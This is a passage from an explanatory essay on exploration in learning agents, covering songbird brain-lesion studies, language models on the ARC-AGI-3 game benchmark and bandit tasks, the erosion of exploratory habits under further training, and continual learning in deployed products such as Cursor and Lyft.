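The research agents in *Long-MDR* lost their variety as a side effect of training, which also changed much else about them. In an adult songbird, an experimenter can directly remove part of the variation in song by silencing a small brain region. The bird still sings the song it learned when young, so it closely resembles a mature agent that stops exploring.

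### How a finch learns its song

A young male finch first memorizes the song of an adult tutor, usually his father. Some weeks later he starts to sing, and his sounds vary greatly from one attempt to the next. He compares his own singing with his memory of the tutor's song, and over two or three months and thousands of attempts he comes to match it more closely. At about 90 days of age, his song crystallizes, meaning that it settles into a form that changes little for months or years.

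A set of brain regions called the motor pathway produces the song. A second circuit, which adjusts the song, runs through the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help animals learn actions. It reaches the motor pathway through a region called LMAN (the lateral magnocellular nucleus of the nidopallium). In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) used drugs to inactivate LMAN in young zebra finches. The birds' sounds and their order immediately became much less variable, and the variation returned when the drugs wore off.

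The damage from losing LMAN depends heavily on the bird's age. Warren (2012) recounts in *Neural mechanisms of hierarchically distinct forms of vocal learning in adult songbirds* that destroying it in a young bird fixes the song early in an abnormally simple form, and the bird learns no more. Scharff and Nottebohm (1991) noted that the same lesion has little effect on the learned song after crystallization. This fits Byrnes's view that a learner needs a push to explore early on, and his worry about removing that push at the wrong time.

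### The variation that remains

An adult's song still varies slightly, and LMAN causes some of that variation. In *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song*, Kao, Doupe and Brainard (2005) found that electrically stimulating LMAN could briefly change a song's pitch or loudness. When Warren inactivated LMAN in adult Bengalese finches, the spread of a syllable's pitch, relative to its average, fell by 28%, while the average pitch stayed the same.

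LMAN is therefore not the only source of variation in adults, and variation in some features of the song may not depend on it at all. *Auditory synapses to song premotor neurons are gated off during vocalization* (2014) reports that lesions of LMAN in six birds had no detectable effect on how much the syllables varied in acoustic entropy, a measure of how noisy a sound is.

Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, tested whether adult Bengalese finches can use the small differences between renditions of their song or whether these are just imprecision. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable as the bird sang and played a burst of white noise over the higher-pitched renditions. The birds quickly lowered the pitch of that syllable without changing the rest of the song. When the computer played the noise over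 the lower-pitched renditions instead, they raised the pitch.

A bird that sang the syllable identically every time could not learn this, because it would hear the noise either always or never. A language model that gives eight identical answers to a maths problem has the same difficulty.

The variation also limits how far a bird can shift its pitch at once. In *Songbirds offer clues to highly practiced motor skills in humans* (2007), UCSF, where the team worked, reports that the researchers could move a syllable's pitch entirely outside its original range, but only in small steps. At each step, some of the bird's ordinary renditions had to be good enough to avoid the noise.

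Tumer suggests that adults need this ability because their bodies keep changing. Muscles tire and neurons die, so commands that once produced the right note may stop doing so. The bird's target song stays the same, but the bird has to keep correcting its singing to match it.

### What the bird can no longer learn

*A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output* (Andalman and Fee, 2009) measured what LMAN contributes to new learning. The researchers played a burst of noise whenever a zebra finch sang a chosen syllable on the wrong side of a pitch threshold, which they reset every morning. The birds shifted the syllable's pitch by about 16 Hz a day, less than a semitone. On alternate days, after about four hours of training, the researchers infused a drug that silenced LMAN. The pitch immediately moved back by 16 Hz on average, and in 30 of 34 trials the bird then set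 off more noise. The birds also stopped learning while the drug was active, although the noise continued.

The drug erased only recent learning. Over many days, the birds accumulated changes much larger than 16 Hz, and most of these remained under the drug. Andalman and Fee infer that LMAN first shifts each rendition in the better direction, and that the motor pathway takes over producing the change within about a day.

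Some of these birds were only 77 days old, so they may not all have finished learning their songs. Warren found the same pattern in Bengalese finches more than 120 days old, but the transfer was slower. Inactivating LMAN undid 47% of a recent shift. When the noise then held the pitch at its new level, inactivation undid 45% in the first two days, 27% on days three and four, and 15% on days five and six, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

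An adult that loses LMAN therefore keeps almost all of its skill but can't adjust its pitch any further. The loss also affects learning from signals other than sound. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* (2022), birds learned to change their pitch in response to stimulation of the skin. Six birds could no longer do this after LMAN lesions, while five that had sham surgery learned as before.

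### Protection from bad feedback

Losing LMAN can also preserve a song. A finch that goes deaf can't hear whether its song is still right, and the song deteriorates. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (2014) reports that 14 young adults deafened at 75 to 80 days old lost nearly all the structure of their songs, typically within a week. In *Neural circuit-wide analysis of changes to gene expression during deafening-induced birdsong destabilization* (2023), pitch variability rose 57% within seven to nine days of deafening but did not change after sham surgery.

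*Interruption of a basal ganglia-forebrain circuit prevents plasticity of learned vocalizations* (Brainard and Doupe, 2000) showed that a lesion of the learning circuit prevents this deterioration in deaf adult zebra finches. So deafness degrades the song only when the circuit is intact. Brainard and Doupe suggest that the circuit responds to the missing feedback as if the bird were singing badly, and keeps making corrections that make the song worse. The circuit may instead just add random changes, which the motor pathway gradually absorbs.

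Later experiments that Warren cites found that lesions of LMAN can even partly reverse the damage after it has begun, both in deafened birds and in birds with tiny injuries to the motor pathway.

The benefit of stopping therefore depends on the quality of the feedback. Suppose a fault in the hospital robot's clock adds ten minutes to every trip on the ramp. A robot that keeps learning will abandon a good route, while a frozen one will keep using it. If the clock works and the ramp really gets slower, the frozen robot will do badly. An adaptive controller with a dead zone makes a similar tradeoff when it ignores small errors that might be noise.

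### Learning without LMAN's variation

Destroying LMAN in adult birds reduces the variation in their songs, but it also removes part of the circuit that does the learning, so reduced variation may not be why these birds stop learning. *Covert skill learning in a cortical-basal ganglia circuit* (Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard, 2012) separated the two effects in adult Bengalese finches.

In one set of experiments, a drug in the motor pathway blocked the signals arriving from LMAN. LMAN stayed active but could no longer affect the song. In the other set, the drug inactivated LMAN. The researchers trained the birds with noise bursts while the drug was working, then washed it out and measured the pitch again. A positive figure is a pitch shift in the direction that avoided the noise.

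| | LMAN's output blocked | LMAN inactivated |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pitch variation | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| Pitch shift during training | 0.20% | −0.19% |
| Pitch shift after the drug had gone | 0.99% | −0.07% |
| Pitch shift in comparison training without the drug | 1.1% | 0.90% |

Both treatments removed almost the same amount of variation, and the birds' pitch did not change reliably during training in either case. But when the researchers unblocked LMAN's output, the birds immediately sang at the better pitch. They had learned as much as birds trained without the drug, while birds whose LMAN had been inactive had learned nothing.

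So the birds could learn from variation that arose elsewhere, presumably in the motor pathway, as long as LMAN was active. The greedy agents of Bastani and colleagues could similarly learn from varied circumstances without exploring on purpose. The lesion experiments are therefore weaker evidence about exploration, because much of what the birds lost was the ability to learn from the variation they still had.

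However, the target in this experiment was easy to reach, even for birds with less variation. Charlesworth and colleagues set the threshold near each syllable's median pitch, so about half of the renditions escaped the noise at first, with or without the drug. A fixed target further away would be a harder test. Suppose a syllable's pitch follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 Hz, and only renditions at least 90 Hz above the average escape. An intact bird would reach that pitch about once in 740 renditions. With the variation cut by 31.7%, it would do so about once in 180,000. The variation that LMAN contributes could therefore matter a great deal when the better song is far from what the bird already sings.

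Other results show that LMAN does more than add random variation, and that adults can change their songs without it. In *Dynamic top-down biasing implements rapid adaptive changes to individual movements* (2023), researchers briefly disrupted LMAN with electrical stimulation just before a syllable, and the learned change in that syllable's pitch disappeared. LMAN was evidently sending a correction timed to that syllable. Warren found that adult Bengalese finches can also learn to reorder their syllables to avoid noise, and that LMAN lesions don't affect this ability. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023) describes zebra finches whose songs broke down after researchers permanently silenced inhibitory neurons in the motor pathway. Their songs recovered even without LMAN.

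Adult finches can also make some corrections without trial and error. In *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* (2024), zebra finches whose pitch had shifted away from its usual value moved it part of the way back after they became deaf, but only if they had heard the mismatch beforehand. They also could not reach a target outside the range of pitches they had recently sung. Planning could replace new experiments only where the birds had recent experience. This limit also applies to Byrnes and Soares's hope that a capable agent can get the benefits of curiosity by planning.

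### Random variation is not a curiosity reward

None of these experiments removed a reward for novelty. LMAN supplies small variations in movement, along with corrections, and the bird doesn't have to find a new pitch interesting to sing it. The nearest equivalent to this variation in a machine is the randomness that an entropy bonus maintains. A bird with a lesion is a poor model of Byrnes's agent, which would keep learning and exploring. It is a better model of an agent that has lost some of both its exploratory behaviour and its ability to learn at the same time.

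The birds' exploration is also very local. Once the noise stops, an adult Bengalese finch goes back to its old song. In Warren's experiments, the noise moved the birds' pitch and then held it in place over 7 to 15 days, but by the third day after it stopped, they had recovered 84% of the way to their original pitch. The variation helps an adult keep to a target it learned in youth, but the bird isn't looking for a better song. Similar variation in the hospital robot might help it adjust its speed on the ramp as its tyres wear, but would not lead it to try the lift.

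### Practice and performance

Male zebra finches sing more varied songs when they are alone and more uniform ones to females. The study described in Neuroscience News' *Practice Really Does Make Perfect* treats singing alone as practice and singing to females as performance. UCSF reports the same difference in earlier work by Brainard's team and others. Brainard theorizes that a bird can safely experiment when nothing depends on the result, and that chemical signals acting on the basal ganglia, rather than a conscious decision, cause the change in variability.

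The learning circuit seems to be adjustable in both directions. In *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit* (Heston, Simon and colleagues, 2018), raising and lowering the activity of parts of the circuit had nearly opposite effects on zebra finches' control of their songs. Song variation also falls with age. *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics* (2014) reported less variation in Bengalese finches about a year old than in finches that had only recently finished learning.

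A developer could copy this arrangement by letting an agent explore only when mistakes would do little harm. The hospital robot might always take its best-rated route when carrying medicines and try the service lift on its empty return trips. It would then discover the repair without delaying a delivery. But practice has to resemble the real task closely enough to be informative. If the robot makes its empty trips mostly at night, it will learn how fast the lift is when nobody else is using it, and may overestimate its speed during visiting hours.

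## Language models in games they have never seen

An adult finch sings the same song for years, so exploration helps it only with small corrections. A deployed agent may face an unfamiliar environment, where it must learn what its actions do before it can do anything useful. If it doesn't explore, it could fail the task entirely, a much bigger loss than taking a slow route.

### Why a good policy for new places includes looking around

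In their 2021 paper on reinforcement learning (RL), *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues imagine a robot that has to feed the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map or peek through the enclosure windows, a method that finds the otters 95% of the time. In training, it learned to read every zoo's map perfectly, so it learned to use maps and never peek. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, peeking is the better choice in a new zoo, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

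Ghosh and colleagues put this formally. Let D be everything the agent saw in training. Many possible environments M are consistent with D, and the agent doesn't know which of them it is in. The expected score of a policy π in a new environment is therefore an average:

expected score of π = average of J(π, M), with M drawn from P(M | D)

Here J(π, M) is the score that π would earn in M, and P(M | D) is the probability that M is the true environment, given the training data. Standard reinforcement learning acts as if there were only one possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The best policy may even take actions that would be wrong in every possible environment if the agent knew which one it was in.

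A guessing game with small pictures of clothing demonstrates the problem. The agent sees a picture and guesses what the item is until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. When it misjudged a new picture, it gave the same wrong answer on every turn.

Suppose the agent gives a new picture a 70% chance of being a shirt, 20% a coat and 10% a dress. If it always answers "shirt", it never finishes 30% of the time. If it guesses at random after the first mistake, it makes 0.9 wrong guesses on average. If it works by elimination, trying shirt, then coat, then dress, it makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that elimination is the best strategy. On the training pictures, all three strategies did equally well, so the training reward did not favor elimination.

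Elimination requires the agent to remember its failed guesses, but not to change its weights. Without that memory, the best it can do is pick each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which results in an average of 1.56 wrong guesses in this example.

Making the agent more random in general, as an entropy bonus does, isn't a reliable substitute, because the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is. It should walk straight to the exit of a maze it knows, but try different turnings in an unfamiliar one.

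### A test with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether language models can do this. It is a set of 135 original games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, without words, numbers or familiar symbols to help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones with new ones.

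Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. It reports a human score of 100% on that basis. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the model needed:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number that a typical successful person needed on their first attempt. If h is 10 and a is 20, the model scores 25%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so a level completed just before that limit earns about 4%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human number.

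Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. A model therefore loses points both if it explores too little to find the rules and if it tries everything.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put frontier AI's score at 0.26% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. The technical paper, dated April, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at release, with 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for the Anthropic model of that name.

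OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from move to move. In the second set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level.

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. The November entries in ARC Prize's *Results* include GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't give the set-up for each score, but its score for GPT-6 matches the one that model got with preserved reasoning.

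Some models reason well about evidence they are given but do badly when they have to collect it themselves. In ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous benchmark, the model sees a few examples and has to work out the rule behind them. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar score on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Different set-ups may explain part of this gap.

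### What the earlier models got wrong

ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games to find out why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed. Its paper, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, describes three common mistakes.

The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. To solve the level, it needed to turn the container the right way and then dip it, but it never combined the two facts into that plan.

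The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its actions on tests that made sense only in Breakout.

The third mistake was to win a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

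Both models had trouble despite pressing plenty of keys. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early and act as if it were certain, much like the agent that keeps answering "shirt". GPT-5.5 tended not to settle on a theory at all. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, and never built a plan around mirroring. A reward for surprise might have made Opus 4.7 test its theories more, but it is harder to see how it would have helped GPT-5.5 settle on one.

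Astra's notes were much more precise. It recorded each game's objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played. Claude Opus 5 had begun to do this in July, when it described a game's reflections with equations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen, so Astra could notice surprises. Soares expects any capable AI to need this ability. The human testers had no such tools, so this test doesn't compare Astra with people.

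ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

### Memory does the work of weight updates

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the program that sends the game's screens to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarizes old material when the record gets too long.

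| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. Keeping a good record of the game seems to help more than thinking longer before each move. TNW also notes that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

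OpenAI had seen the same effect in the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarized old moves (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In the standard harness, it had to work out the game again at every turn, and eventually it could no longer see its early moves. Some of the mistakes in the 160 recorded games may therefore have been failures of memory. ARC Prize replied that using one set-up for all models keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports scores from both set-ups.

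Astra's weights don't change during a game in either harness, so everything it learns about the game is in its context, the text and images it can refer to as it works. This fits the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, in which the best policy for an unfamiliar environment depends on what the agent remembers.

It also supports part of Byrnes's case for removing the curiosity reward. Astra's weights were fixed while it played, so no curiosity reward could have been driving it. It explored because training had given it a policy that explores when the rules are unknown. The frozen Mario agent also explored without a reward, but it did badly once the scenery changed, whereas Astra did well in games whose rules and appearance were both new.

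### Whether a novelty bonus produced the habit

Astra's training may still have included a reward for novelty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the training only as a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that it was OpenAI's largest training run and that other models helped supervise it. Neither mentions such a reward, but companies rarely publish their reward formulas, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none.

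Astra could have learned to explore in other ways. Its pre-training text presumably included many accounts of people investigating things, and many reinforcement learning tasks reward an agent for finding information it needs later. If OpenAI did use a bonus, the result would still fit Byrnes's proposal, which allows curiosity early on. To test the proposal directly, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, remove the bonus from one partway through, and compare how they handle new games.

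How new the games were to Astra also matters. The foundation thinks frontier models had trained on large numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. Early tests support this. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but left it at 0% on another.

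### What the games leave out

ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's result proof of artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world.

The rules are deterministic and nothing on the screen changes until the model acts, so a model that has seen what a key does in a given situation never needs to check again. Later levels add new rules, but the model knows to expect them when a level starts. The hospital robot gets no such signal when someone repairs the lift. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a model can build a world model quickly, but not that it will notice when an old one has gone out of date.

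Mistakes in these games also have minor consequences. Some games have an undo key, and a wasted move only lowers the score. A robot carrying a patient's medicine takes a larger risk when it tries an unfamiliar lift.

Finally, a model can't score in these games without exploring, because it starts with no method that works. Many deployed agents already have a method that works fairly well, as the bandit player does with option A. A model that explores in these games may still settle for an adequate option when it already has one.

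### Models that settle for the first good button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three of Google's Gemma2 language models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) on bandit problems, where an agent can easily settle on one option early. Each model saw a list of coloured buttons and the rewards from its earlier presses, and could press 50 times.

With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 4 on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons.

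The largest model did this even when it had worked out that it should explore. Schmied and colleagues asked it to rate the buttons by a standard formula, average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. It correctly identified the button with the highest rating 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This is a problem for the idea that an agent will explore once it has learned that information is useful.

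The model was much better at using information than at collecting it. When the experiment began with one press of every button, the largest model did almost as well as the formula.

Reinforcement learning on these problems made the smallest model explore more. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level after 30,000 updates. The reward for a press included what the model earned in the rest of the game, so later rewards could make up for what an early test lost. This was not true of unusual attempts in the maths training that Cui and colleagues studied.

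Adding a bonus of one point for each untried button raised the share from about 50% to 70% and reduced regret. The bonus is a simple curiosity reward that applied only during training, so the exploration that remained afterwards was a learned habit, as Byrnes's proposal requires. But the bonus stayed on until training ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would have survived further training without it.

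These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any frontier models. Astra's success doesn't show whether they're right, because its games had no adequate button that it could have kept pressing instead of exploring.

### How further training can wear the habit away

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, studies what happens when training continues after an agent has learned to act on information. Suppose a notice at the hospital entrance shows whether the lift is working, and the robot has learned to use it to choose its route. If the lift almost always works, nearly all further training rewards the robot for heading to the lift. Each update makes that choice slightly more likely, even on days when the notice shows that the lift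 is broken.

Galozy measures how strongly an agent's choice depends on such information with a number d. It is 2 if the agent always acts differently in the two cases and 0 if the information makes no difference. The training objective is

J = (1 − δ) · J₀ + δ · J₁

where J₀ is the reward in the common case, J₁ is the reward in the rare case, and δ is how often the rare case occurs. Let k be how strongly improvement in the common case pushes d down, and L the most that the rare case can push in any direction. Galozy proves that a small training step reduces d whenever

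δ < k / (k + L)

If L is nine times k, this happens when the rare case makes up less than 10% of training. The theorem applies only if k is positive, meaning improvement in the common case pushes d down. Whether it does depends on the task and the network.

Galozy trained small networks to see a signal, wait through some distractions, and then choose the action that matched the signal. The two signals were equally common until d was above 1.9, and then training continued with one signal appearing 98% of the time. Average d fell to 1.37. The reward for the common signal stayed close to its maximum, while performance on the rare one got worse. When the common signal appeared 90% of the time, d fell only to 1.85. Networks four times as large did no better.

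This experiment tested whether agents keep using information they receive automatically, not whether they keep looking for it. But an agent that no longer acts on the notice gains nothing by reading it, so the habit of looking would probably fade too. The networks were tiny, and training shrank all their weights slightly at each step, which may have helped erase the rarely used distinction. Galozy does not claim that exploration always collapses.

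Ghosh and colleagues found a related decline in a larger network. They trained an agent with PPO on 50 mazes and tested it on new ones. Its score on the new mazes fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started with.

A frozen model can't lose its habits this way, so Astra will explore a new game next year as well as it does now. Byrnes's agent keeps learning after its curiosity reward ends, and if its work is mostly routine, that learning could gradually remove the exploration it is supposed to rely on. Its ordinary rewards might not reveal the decline, so its developers would have to test it now and then in situations it rarely meets in its daily work.

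## Products that keep learning from their users

A frozen model keeps its mistakes along with its good behavior, because its weights can't change when customers accept or reject what it offers. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that many deployed agents should learn from such reactions for as long as they run.

Behdin and colleagues criticize a routine they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance has fallen too far. AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, and a network that steered stratospheric balloons were both deployed with fixed weights. Behdin and colleagues accept a fixed policy when an agent can fully master its task, as a program has done with checkers. Their argument covers what they call "measurable deployment", where the agent still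 receives a trustworthy reward after deployment and its surroundings are too complex for it to find the best policy with the capacity, time and data it has.

This supports updating the weights, which Byrnes's agent would do anyway, but not adding a curiosity reward. The products that Behdin and colleagues cite are therefore relevant to Byrnes's proposal mainly for how much exploration their learning needs.

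### A definition of never stopping

Behdin and colleagues rely on a definition from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*: a problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. To make this exact, Abel and colleagues start from a set of policies that the agent can switch between. For a neural network, the set might contain every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule σ picks a policy from the set after each history h, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far:

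policy in use after history h = σ(h)

The agent has stopped learning if one policy from the set matches everything it will do from then on, whatever happens. The problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the chosen set of policies. Suppose an agent chooses between option A and option B, which changes over time, and retries B some steps after each failure. If the set contains only "always play A" and "always play B", the agent never settles on either, so it is a continual learner. If the set also contains the retry rule, the same agent has followed one fixed policy all along. Abel and colleagues accept this, but reply that hardware and design usually leave developers little freedom in choosing the set. Even so, the definition doesn't establish that an agent needs new weights, because a frozen language model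 with a long record of its work can also keep changing what it does.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent in a grid world that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step there is a 0.1% chance that the version changes, and the agent can't see which one it is in. They compared two agents. After each step, the first moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence, while the second made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped adjusting them at all. The first agent earned more. Both took a random action 15% of the time throughout, so exploration can't explain the gap. The second agent was still exploring after its estimates stopped changing, but it could no longer use what it found.

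### Why the world outgrows the agent

The "big world hypothesis", which Behdin and colleagues take from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, holds that the world is more complex than any agent in it can represent. A small network might be unable to store how busy every hospital corridor is at every hour of the year, but it could still do well by keeping good estimates for this week and overwriting them next week. Continuing to learn can therefore help even if the world follows fixed rules, because the agent can use its limited capacity for its current situation.

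Behdin and colleagues also describe four kinds of change after deployment. The agent's own actions can change its surroundings, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes. Seasons, wear and markets also change the surroundings, independently of the agent. The people in charge can change the goal, for example by deciding that a hospital robot should be quiet at night even if that makes it slower. And eventually the agent meets situations that its training never covered.

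These facts alone don't show that a deployed agent should never stop learning. If no fixed policy is the best possible, the best possible agent keeps changing. But a developer has to choose between a fixed policy and an actual learning algorithm, which may fit noise or lose plasticity. Experiments are needed to find out whether the algorithm does better.

### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues provide a small experiment of their own. An agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while rust builds up in the joint. At each step, the rust slows the rod in proportion to its speed:

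slowing = b · speed

The number b grows roughly with the square of time, so a push that was once strong enough eventually fails to raise the rod. One agent kept learning for all 250,000 steps. The researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved copies without further updates. The later copies did as well as the learner when there was no rust, but with rust the copies got worse while the learner stayed close to its best. This pattern held over 30 runs.

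The copies were renewed at intervals, so the test is also evidence against retraining too slowly. However, the researchers chose how fast the joint rusted, and slower rust would have favoured the copies. They also note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

The test shows the harm of frozen weights but very little about exploration. Unlike the robot that missed the lift repair, the agent detects the change without trying anything new, because rust weakens the pushes it already uses.

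### Cursor and the value of staying quiet

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to Behdin and colleagues, Cursor releases a version of Tab's model, collects users' reactions and has the data for the next update within 1.5 to 2 hours. They report that Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

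If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. The new one would make 79 and users would accept 32% of them, which is again about 25. Rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. Tab therefore seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which spares programmers many interruptions.

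Behdin and colleagues give no baseline for these figures. Comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself would measure the value of continued learning. If the baseline were instead an older model trained in another way, the result would also reflect every other difference between the two.

Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely after a good reward and less likely after a bad one. The method learns only from actions the model takes, so if the model stopped making suggestions in some kind of file, it could not learn that users had come to want them there.

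At Cursor's scale, very little exploration is enough to prevent this. If 1% of requests come from such files and the model still makes a suggestion for one in a thousand of those, it gets 4,000 reactions a day.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the updated model before releasing it. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

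These gains are modest, and they may not depend on the world changing. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest part to simulate. Training on real users corrects the mismatch between simulated and real users, which would exist even if programmers never changed. A single round of such training might provide much of the benefit, so a fair test of continual learning would compare the continually updated model with a copy that had trained on real users and then stopped.

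Acceptance is also an imperfect reward. GitHub originally optimized Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began measuring how much suggested code users kept.

### Lyft's drivers

Lyft's system is a clearer case of an agent that learns as it works. Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company matches waiting passengers with available drivers. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe an algorithm that estimates V, the amount a driver can expect to earn in the coming hours from a given place and time. Leaving out cancellations and a discount for later earnings, it scores a trip as:

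score = fare + V(destination) − V(current position)

Suppose a driver's current position is worth $22. A $20 trip to a quiet suburb worth $12 scores 10 (20 + 12 − 22). A $16 trip to a busy district worth $24 scores 18 (16 + 24 − 22), so it is the better match despite the lower fare. The algorithm picks the set of matches with the highest total score.

It then moves V a small part of the way towards what happened. If that part is a tenth, the $16 trip raises the value of the driver's starting position from $22 to $23.80. When a driver waits without a passenger, the value of that position falls slightly. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when there were many passengers and few drivers, the estimates rose above the previous week's and came back down within days.

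Lyft tested the algorithm in 2021 by switching it on and off across whole regions for several hours at a time. An ordinary A/B test would have failed because both groups would have shared the same drivers. With the new algorithm on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and passengers cancelled 3% less often. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

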